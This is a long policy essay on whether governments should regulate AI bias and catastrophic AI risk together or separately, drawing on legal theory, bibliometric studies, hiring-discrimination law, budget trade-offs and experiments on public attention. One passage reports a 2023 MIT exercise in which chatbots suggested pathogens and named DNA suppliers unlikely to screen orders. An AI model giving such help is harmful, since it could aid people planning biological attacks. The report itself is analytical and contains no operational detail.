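Okezue Bell, a student activist, and Marc Rotenberg, the head of an AI policy centre, blamed the US Congress's inaction on AI on the quarrel between the two research communities in *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, published in The Hill in 2023. They argued that the experts who should have guided lawmakers had given them a false choice between present and future harms. Tokson and colleagues add that fear of catastrophe can win support for regulation from people who don't usually worry about discrimination. Both claims are plausible, but neither article tests them, and Congress fails to pass bills for many other reasons.

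A coalition needs some way to act while its members disagree about what matters most. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one in the 1990s and called it an incompletely theorized agreement. People may agree to protect endangered species, for example, although some feel a duty to nature, some want stable ecosystems and others hope for new medicines. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, distinguishes three forms:

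- **Agreement on a general principle:** people accept the principle but disagree about what it requires. Legislators have created agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "reasonable", and left others to decide what that meant.
- **Agreement on a mid-level principle:** people agree that governments may not discriminate by race, but disagree both about the theory of equality behind this and about cases such as affirmative action.
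- **Agreement on a particular result:** people accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and its application to one driver, without sharing a theory of punishment.

Sunstein is most interested in agreement on particular results, because judges must decide cases quickly and live with colleagues whose values they don't share. In the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, by contrast, people who disagree about particulars agree on abstract principles. For AI policy, a particular result might be a rule allowing auditors to examine a model before its release. One supporter might want the rule because of biased rankings and another because of biological weapons.

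In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such agreements between researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about its long-term effects. They think the method is suitable when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They argue that policymakers will take a united group more seriously than competing interest groups, and that the chance to influence AI policy may not last. They cite three historical cases in support.

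Stix and Maas cite nanotechnology as a warning. In 2003, the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in public over what the technology could do. The dispute reduced a complicated field to a caricature of two sides, and Stix and Maas think researchers missed an opportunity to get politicians interested in developing nanotechnology responsibly.

Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is a happier example. In the 1970s, scientists worried about new infectious diseases and the ethics of reshaping life. They met with lawyers at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and set shared standards. Their openness reportedly encouraged a better-informed public debate.

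The third case is missile defence. An early American plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in 1946. By the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists had united against systems for shooting down ballistic missiles. They agreed on concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials and kept in touch with Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit them with preparing the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

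Three chosen cases can't establish that unity generally works, since other united groups may have failed. Some of the cases also match the AI dispute better than others. The scientists at Asilomar were setting rules for their own laboratories, while AI researchers want governments to restrain powerful companies. The opposition to missile defence is a closer match, because people from different disciplines supported one specific demand. But they were all trying to reduce the danger of nuclear war, whereas people who work on bias and catastrophic risk want to prevent different harms.

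Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the AI communities could cooperate: research that others might misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities shape what people see and think. Discrimination in hiring or policing is not among them, so a coalition could succeed in all four areas and leave the most familiar forms of bias unaddressed.

Stix and Maas also list drawbacks of their proposal. An agreement may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It is also temporary, and if the groups settle on a policy too early, they may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better one. If the wording is vague, they may agree only that developers should be "responsible", which hides the disagreement and produces no policy. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to specify concrete actions.

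Recent American politics shows both the strength of such a coalition and a way to divide it. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. A letter published by the National Consumer Law Center (2025) in May opposed this on both safety and civil rights grounds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the measure after state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties campaigned against it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The state officials were also defending their own powers, so the vote was not simply a victory for people worried about AI. A coalition can also agree to stop a bill more easily than it can agree on the text of a new one.

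The idea returned in June 2026 in a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It dealt mainly with developers of frontier models and left most deployers outside its direct scope, PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported. More than 130 organisations, including unions and consumer groups, opposed it in a letter described in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They feared that companies would use it to challenge state laws on civil rights, child safety and fraud, according to the text published by Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising. Roll Call reported that a safety group was also dissatisfied because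 the draft did too little about advanced AI.

A later proposal would be more tempting to people who worry mainly about catastrophe. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a single bill to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. A safety group could see the government get a power the group has long wanted it to have, in exchange for accepting the loss of state protections against bias. Groups that had agreed only to oppose the earlier measures would have no shared position on that trade.

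### What the two research fields share

A lasting coalition would be easier to build if researchers on bias and catastrophic risk already worked together, but most do not. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, however, because 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers had touched on both subjects, judging by the keywords the study used to classify papers.

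*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines whether papers in AI ethics and AI safety discuss each other's ideas. It covers 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 are on AI ethics and make up the complete proceedings of that field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with their earlier collection of safety papers and added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. They collected papers up to July 2025.

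Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. The engagement score measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measures how far it combines their concerns. A paper on jailbreaks that never mentions AI ethics gets 1 for engagement, while one that develops a method to serve both fields gets 4 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high and sorted the papers into four modes by whether each score was high or low.

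| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: concerns from both fields, but little discussion of their differences | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging: joint work that also faces the disagreements | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: an attempt to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |

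Few papers in either field were confrontational, despite the public quarrels. The share was 1.48 percent for ethics papers, over four times the 0.34 percent for safety papers. Safety papers were more likely to bridge the fields, at 2.14 percent against 1.19 percent. These percentages exclude 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but the scores behind their 95.4 percent figure can't detect a refusal. A specialist paper on a technical fault gets the lowest scores just because it never mentions the other field. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40 percent of the safety papers did refer to the other field, though usually in passing.

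The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, including every paper that the AI model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they initially matched the model at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their scores where those reasons convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not an independent check. The researchers looked at only 100 of the papers that the model had called disengaged, so the model may have missed some that bridge the fields. Such errors could change the small categories considerably, but they probably wouldn't overturn the finding that most papers don't engage.

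The fields nevertheless study many of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both address:

- systems whose workings or decisions people can't understand
- badly specified requirements for what a system should do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- inadequate governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that perform worse when real data differ from training data
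- malicious use

AI ethics and AI safety research also overlap on solutions, including ways to learn human values, prevent misuse and explain a system's decisions. But researchers in the two fields often have different aims for the same work. Ethics researchers study explanations partly so that people can challenge a decision, while safety researchers look inside models to monitor and control their behaviour. When data changes, ethics researchers examine whether a system stays fair, and safety researchers examine whether it keeps working. Some subjects barely overlap. For example, AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves were discussed mostly in the safety papers, and the management of workers by algorithms mostly in the ethics papers.

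These shared problems are a good reason to fund research jointly, but a weaker reason to pass a single law. Both fields need to know whether a benchmark measures what its designers claim, so a government could pay one institute to find out. But a rejected applicant needs a right to an explanation that she can understand and use in a complaint, while a safety inspector needs access to the model's internals and perhaps the power to stop its release. Research on how models reach decisions would help both, but a legislature would still have to write two different rules. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh claim only that researchers can work on common problems. They leave aside the conflicts over values and funding, which a government would have to settle.

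A joint policy could still work despite the lack of contact between the two groups of researchers, because officials can consult both. They may have to, because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing abusive language in AI models have made the models more biased against marginalised groups. If separate regulators handled safety and discrimination, one could order such a change without checking its effect on the other's area. A joint regulator, or two regulators with a duty to consult each other, could test for both effects first.

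## The case for treating the two risks separately

Bias and catastrophic risk differ in what officials can measure, whom they must regulate, when they must act and how much they can publish, so a policy that suits one may suit the other badly. A person can therefore want separate policies while taking both risks seriously. Supporters of separation also argue more generally that separate aims need separate tools and that aims often conflict. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) concentrate on the conflicts. The eleven lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford, criticise proposals that promise to make AI safe, fair, accurate and private all at once.

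### What officials can measure

Suppose a hiring tool screens 200 men and 200 women, and selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 30 percent, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The tool would have had to select at least 80 women to pass. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because if the tool were equally likely to select a man or a woman, a difference this large would appear less than once in 20,000 rounds of hiring.

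The ratio alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law on discrimination at work, and the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* describes four-fifths as a "rule of thumb" for drawing attention to serious gaps. An employer that hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but one more hire could reverse the result, so the agencies would normally want more data. A high ratio can also be misleading. Suppose an employer's policy of rejecting everyone with an arrest record excludes 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants. The ratio is 90 to 96, or 0.94, well above four-fifths. The agencies would still find adverse impact if the sample were large, because Hispanic applicants would be two and a half times as likely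 to be excluded.

Suppose AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, and the probability of ten years without a disaster is about 99.9 percent. If the yearly risk were ten times greater, the average would rise to 1,000 deaths a year, but the probability of ten years without a disaster would fall only to 99.0 percent. A regulator who at first thought the two levels of risk equally likely would, after ten years without a disaster, still give the higher one a probability of 49.8 percent. To be 95 percent confident from the record alone that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000, the regulator would need almost 30,000 years without a disaster.

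Regulators can gather evidence about catastrophic risk before a disaster, as supporters of a joint policy can point out, by testing models' abilities and studying near misses. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains why such evidence is hard to interpret. Its main example is the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which tied safety precautions to a model's abilities. The policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Kasirzadeh objects that the company gave no rigorous reason for those thresholds, and that a developer could argue for higher ones to escape stricter rules. A model that passes its tests may also still be dangerous, because red teamers may be less inventive than real attackers and nobody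 can try every possible input.

Americans also disagree about how to measure bias. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal Justice Department opinion, concludes that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results, regardless of intent, will start making decisions by race. The opinion cites the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that discarding them broke discrimination law.

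The EEOC planned to withdraw the guidelines effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Employers would remain liable under the statute for unjustified practices that disadvantage one group, and some states and cities require bias audits of hiring tools. But evidence of such practices could become harder to obtain, because the EEOC (2026) has also proposed to end employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their staff and plans to drop the duty to keep records that let investigators analyse hiring methods by group.

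The evidence for the two risks therefore differs less than the two calculations suggest, but it still differs. Two people who disagree about whether a ratio of 0.6 is unlawful can still agree that it is 0.6, while their estimates for the disaster may differ by a factor of a thousand. A law that required proof of past harm would work fairly well for hiring tools but would hardly ever let a regulator act against a catastrophic risk.

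### Many deployers and few developers

The US hiring guidelines cover most private employers with at least 15 workers, as well as unions, employment agencies and public bodies, but only a few companies build frontier models. A regulator could send experts into each of those companies for months, but it would have to supervise employers mainly through complaints, records and spot checks. Guha and colleagues write that several US agencies already oversee AI in their own fields, including medical devices, housing, consumer finance and employment. A government that puts bias under an AI law may duplicate work that specialists already do.

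The contrast between many deployers and few developers may not last. According to Guha and colleagues, better algorithms have brought some abilities of frontier models to smaller ones. If dangerous abilities spread to small models that anyone can download, a regulator may have far more than a few developers to watch. The public website Hugging Face already held over 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote. Companies also design products to fall just below regulatory thresholds, as Nvidia did with a slower chip after the US banned exports of its most powerful chips to China.

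Looking at developers one at a time can also miss danger, because an attacker might combine several models that are each safe alone, as Kasirzadeh describes. The few large developers also matter for bias, because they can correct a fault in a shared model once. A regulator that dealt only with employers would have to find that fault in every tool built on the model.

Expertise is also scarce. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than one percent of AI PhD graduates entered public service in 2022. Two regulators would compete for these few graduates unless they shared technical staff. The difference in targets supports separate inspection methods but only weakly supports separate teams of experts.

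### Redress and prevention

Someone denied a job because of a biased tool can sometimes get the job later or receive money instead. US law tests such claims in three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less unequal results that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to apply this test more leniently, so that almost any practice with a rational business purpose would pass.

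Courts cannot remedy a disaster that kills a million people, so regulators have to act before it happens. Kasirzadeh suggests that developers of the most capable models should have to prove that their models are safe, instead of regulators having to prove that they are dangerous. Strict rules would apply at lower levels of estimated risk. Developers would test for longer and in more varied conditions, and release models in stages, with a new safety evaluation at each stage. Imposing all of this on a small company that sells CV-sorting software would be excessive.

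Prevention can go wrong even for frontier models. A licensing scheme would need a dedicated agency and standards for judging models before release, which could take years to set up, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on the article by Guha and colleagues. Licensing might also exclude smaller companies and hinder useful safety research. The US government has so far avoided compulsory licences. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share frontier models with federal evaluators, and expressly ruled out using the order to require licences, according to a Hoover Institution paper.

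Both risks need checks before and after release. Bias needs to be prevented because few job applicants ever discover a pattern of bias, and the EU's rules on training data are meant to help prevent it. Catastrophic risk needs checks after release because people may find new ways to misuse a model that passed every test. But acting too late would do so much more harm in a catastrophe that a government could reasonably give officials the power to block a frontier model without giving them the same power over every hiring tool.

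### Openness and secrecy

Publishing a laboratory's error rates for different groups helps expose bias, because affected people can use them in complaints and other researchers can check the calculations. Safety tests, however, can produce information that is dangerous to publish. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Guha and colleagues describe, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and named companies that were unlikely to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A public body that tests for this kind of help has to keep many details secret, and if it also handles bias, its officials may become secretive about both. The Home Office was slow to tell even the data protection regulator about bias in police facial recognition, although the results would not have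 helped anyone plan an attack.

Guha and colleagues doubted that the chatbots had added much danger, because they found similar pointers on Wikipedia. That comparison is out of date now that a model has outperformed most virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. But Guha and colleagues also observed that public attempts to test models had drawn attention to poor laboratory safety and other gaps in protection against biological weapons, which governments could fix whether or not AI was involved. They added that much of what people know about large models comes from open research. Safety work therefore benefits from openness, while bias audits need some secrecy because they often use records of applicants' ethnicity.

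A single regulator could decide what to publish document by document. It could announce that a model had failed a biology test while withholding the questions and answers, and publish a hiring tool's selection rates without naming any applicant. The need for secrecy justifies different rules on publication, and perhaps a separate secure team, but not keeping the two groups of officials from talking to each other.

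### Tinbergen's rule

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen found that a government normally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent economic targets, a result economists call Tinbergen's rule. The targets were figures such as a level of employment, and the instruments were things the government could adjust, such as a tax rate. Applied to AI, the rule suggests that no single instrument can be set correctly for both bias and catastrophic risk.

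Two equations show why. Let B be the number of unfair rejections a government prevents in a year and C the number of expected deaths. Let x and y be the amounts of two instruments, and let a, b, c and d measure what one unit of each instrument achieves:

B = ax + by

C = cx + dy

If the government chooses B and C, it can usually solve the equations for x and y. The exception is when ad = bc, because the two instruments then affect the two harms in the same proportion and work as a single instrument. If the government has only x, its choice of B determines x, which in turn sets C equal to cx.

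Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can hire only generalist AI inspectors, and that each team prevents 1,000 unfair rejections and 10 expected deaths a year. The government wants to prevent 6,000 rejections and 30 deaths a year. It needs six teams to meet the first target but only three to meet the second, so no number of teams meets both exactly. Now suppose it can hire specialists instead. Each team of hiring auditors prevents 2,000 rejections a year, and each team of model testers prevents 15 deaths. Three teams of auditors and two of testers meet both targets, so the government pays for five teams instead of six.

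The example also shows that the rule proves little, because it is about hitting targets exactly. If six general teams prevented 60 expected deaths instead of 30, the only objection would be the cost of the sixth team, and if general inspectors were cheap enough, they would be the better choice. The rule also allows one instrument to serve several aims. A legal right to inspect models can reduce both risks, provided that the government has another instrument to adjust.

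It is also hard to decide what counts as a target. Bias against women and bias against an ethnic minority may need different corrections, and so may biological attacks and loss of control. Applying Tinbergen's rule strictly would produce dozens of policies, not two. The rule is also about the number of instruments, and one statute can contain many, as the EU's AI Act does with its separate rules for uses and models. It is therefore a good argument against relying on one tool, such as a single compute threshold, for every harm, but it has no bearing on how many documents or departments a government should have.

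### When aims conflict

Guha and colleagues borrow the idea of alignment from AI safety, where it means getting a system to do what people intend, and apply it to regulation. A regulation can fail in two ways. First, it can be mismatched, meaning that companies can obey it without reducing the harm. For example, some companies try to meet the four-fifths rule by removing information that correlates with race or sex. If they remove the information that best predicts how well someone will do the job, the tool becomes less accurate without necessarily becoming fairer. Second, a regulation can achieve its goal but make it harder to achieve something else people care about. These conflicts are hard to see in vague proposals and appear once officials write precise rules.

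The best-documented conflict in the case for separation is between checking for bias and protecting privacy. Privacy law in the US, as in Europe, restricts the data needed to check for bias. US federal agencies, for example, must collect as little personal information as possible. When an executive order on racial justice required agencies to assess whether their programmes treated groups unequally, 21 of 25 reported data problems that hindered the work. But a government would face this conflict even if its AI strategy didn't cover catastrophic risk.

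Efforts to reduce bias and catastrophic risk conflict over models that anyone can download. Suppose a government fears that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and requires a licence to obtain a copy. A university team wants to check whether the model ranks identical CVs differently when the names change. With its own copy, the team can run the test thousands of times, look inside the model and let others repeat the work. Without a licence, it has to use the developer's online service, and the developer may limit the tests or change the model halfway through. The restriction makes an attack a little harder but also makes bias harder to find. Guha and colleagues warn that registration rules could slow public understanding of AI in this way, although they don't estimate by how much. An exemption for universities would help, but it would also create more copies that somebody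 could leak.

The conflict would still exist if different departments handled the two risks. The safety department might impose the licence without asking what it would do to research on bias, and the university team would discover the problem when its application stalled. Someone has to decide whether the added safety is worth the lost research, and that is easier if one policy gives an official the job. Guha and colleagues don't propose to separate bias from catastrophic risk. They advise the US government not to create a new super-agency for AI, and to start with better reporting of harms and better supervision of private auditors. Their article is a strong argument against promising every aim at once, but a government can admit that its aims conflict and still deal with them in one policy.

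### Priorities when money is short

The hardest conflict is over money. In principle, officials could compare projects by the expected harm each prevents per pound. Suppose again that the government is choosing between audits of hiring tools and tests of frontier models, and that each costs £10 million a year and it can afford only one. The audits would prevent 5,000 unfair rejections, at £2,000 each. The tests would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by a tenth, so their value depends on how likely the disaster would be without them. The last column below shows how many unfair rejections would have to be as bad as one death for the two projects to be equally good. All the figures are invented.

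| Yearly chance of disaster without the tests | Expected deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented | Rejections equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | £10,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | £1 million | 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | £100 million | 50,000 |

If the chance is 1 in 100, almost everybody would choose the tests, since few people think five unfair job rejections are as bad as a death. If it is 1 in a million, only someone who considers a death worse than 50,000 unfair job rejections should choose them. Two officials with the same moral views could therefore make opposite decisions because they estimate the chance differently.

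In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. They accept that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late to act, but they argue that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. Defenders of forecasting can answer that a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to choose a budget, and that spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or the spending is useless. Officials can't avoid a judgment, but the table shows how little a calculation helps when the plausible probabilities range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

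People who worry most about catastrophe often also include human extinction in the calculation. It would kill about eight billion people, 8,000 times as many as the disaster in the table. Even at 1 in a million, the tests would then prevent 800 expected deaths a year, at £12,500 each. Anyone who also counts the people who would never be born gets a far larger figure. Critics find this suspicious, because almost any extinction scenario would then outrank a harm that auditors can measure, however weak the evidence for the scenario.

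People who work on bias might object that the calculation treats 5,000 unfair rejections as 5,000 separate events. If many employers use the same model, one person may be rejected repeatedly and lose a career instead of a single job. The losses may also fall mainly on people who are already poor or excluded, and a simple total gives those losses no extra weight. Finally, auditors can check after a year whether selection rates have changed, but nobody can observe whether the tests reduced the chance of disaster by a tenth. A cautious treasury may prefer the project whose results it can check, although a treasury that always chose this way would neglect rare disasters of every kind.

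With separate budgets, officials would not have to make this comparison in their daily work, but someone would still have to decide the size of each budget. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) offer a tool that makes such choices visible by scoring a policy document separately on five goals, which include civil and human rights as well as safety and security. They assume that one policy can pursue several goals, and that the weight of each is a political choice. The scores measure what a document emphasises, not whether the policy would work, so a minister couldn't use them to decide how to spend £10 million. But voters could use them to see whether a strategy that claims to balance the two risks is almost entirely about one of them.

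### Separate tools in one strategy

Most of these arguments support separate tools, and a government can put separate tools into one strategy. The most convincing arguments are the differences in evidence and in the harm caused by acting late. They justify a different standard of proof for each risk. They also justify a power to stop the release of a frontier model, though the same power would be disproportionate for an ordinary hiring tool. The need to keep some safety findings secret justifies different rules on publication. The contrast between many deployers and few developers holds for now, but lawmakers shouldn't rely on it for long. Tinbergen's rule and the conflicts between aims do not show that a joint strategy must fail, and the conflicts are a reason to have one.

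Complete separation would be hard to maintain when employers use general-purpose models. An equality regulator and a safety regulator would both examine the model behind a retailer's hiring tool, and if one ordered a change to the model, the other's tests could be out of date. The regulators could still use different tests, staff and legal powers, but each would need to know when the other had ordered a change.

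The case for separation is strongest against a shared budget divided by a single formula, because the split would depend mostly on a probability that nobody can establish. A government could instead set a minimum budget for each risk and debate the rest openly. That would not settle how many unfair rejections are as bad as a death, but it would prevent a change in one uncertain estimate from leaving either risk unfunded.

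## Whether concern about catastrophe draws attention away from bias

Many people who work on bias believe that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from it. If they are right, a joint policy would tend to neglect bias, whatever its stated commitments, and a minimum budget for each risk would be close to essential. The worry is about a decade old but became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Critics often add that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, because people worrying about future machines pay less attention to products already on sale.

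The word "distract" covers three different claims. Members of the public might worry less about bias after hearing that AI could kill everyone. Politicians might neglect discrimination because they spend their time on catastrophe. Or governments might give work on catastrophe money and staff that would otherwise have gone to equality. Any of these could be true without the others. Voters might care about bias while ministers ignored it, and a minister might make speeches about extinction without spending much to prevent it.

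An experiment can test whether concern about catastrophe draws the public's attention away from bias. Testing this for politicians would mean comparing what they did about bias before and after catastrophe became a higher priority for them, and looking for signs that the new priority caused any change. The most convincing evidence about funding would be a decision by officials to refuse money for work on bias in order to pay for work on catastrophe. A larger budget for catastrophe isn't enough, because the budget for bias may be small for other reasons.

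*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies a similar test to the effects that critics blame on talk of existential risk. The test is whether the effect is real, whether such talk caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. Critics say, for example, that the warnings have increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made more people worry about existential risk. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when warnings are very abstract, deal only with systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly play down current harms.

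### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

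Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would appear true by chance.

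| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
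| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly, though they should have fallen if concern about catastrophe crowded out other worries. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

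The fall of 0.42 points in May is the awkward result. It just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in June. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among those participants. But chance alone would rarely produce two results so far apart. Half of the May participants were British, while all of the June participants were American. In May, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap, and the article gives no separate result for Britons.

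The experiments also have limits that apply to all the figures. Five headlines moved concern about existential risk by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which might be too little to displace other concerns. Participants could rate both risks highly, but people have limited time to read about them, so the ratings might not show whether one risk draws attention away from the other. Years of coverage might also have an effect that one sitting does not. "Immediate harm" combined bias with misinformation, job losses and other problems, so someone who became less worried about bias and more worried about jobs might have given the same rating.

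Jobs may compete with bias for public attention more than catastrophe does. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises more when the subject is employment, relationships or mental health. If they are right, catastrophe holds public attention poorly and is unlikely to draw it away from bias. However, bias is not among their main examples of subjects that do hold attention.

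Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments than the results support. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) still calls the question contested. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

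### Political attention

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the best-known official complaint about political attention in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). After hearing from 41 expert witnesses, it concluded that the UK government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It based this partly on the government's actions over seven months of 2023.

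In April, ministers gave £100 million to a new taskforce meant to build up British AI and encourage the use of safe models. In June, they announced a world summit on AI safety. In July, they disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and adoption of AI. In September, they renamed the taskforce to emphasise frontier risks and disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By November, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its work on the use of AI in public services had gone back to civil servants. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, told the committee that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks.

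This shows a change in priorities, but it is weaker evidence about bias than it first appears. The peers mainly complained that the government was neglecting commercial opportunity. They wanted more computing power, skilled workers and support for university spin-out companies. The near-term risks they considered most urgent were cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. They did warn that language models were "particularly prone to discrimination and bias", and they asked the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to AISI. But a government could have followed most of their advice while doing little about biased hiring tools.

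Some of those who made the distraction claim wanted less regulation of AI rather than more protection from bias. One of the two witnesses the peers cited for the claim was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, Woollacott reported a similar complaint from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted ministers to consider how to speed up innovation and adoption.

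Several witnesses disagreed with the committee's diagnosis. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought its rhetoric had changed but its work was still balanced. The peers found some support for this, including a £400,000 competition for ways to make AI fairer. Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, argued that the national security problems were urgent and had to come first. Jonathan Camrose, the minister, admitted that the government's "tone" had veered between innovation and risk, but said he had closed the advisory bodies to make the government more agile. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises the peers on different grounds, arguing that their list of immediate harms gave too little weight to people in poorer countries. On that view, shifting attention from future to present risks does not guarantee that it reaches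 the people who are worst off.

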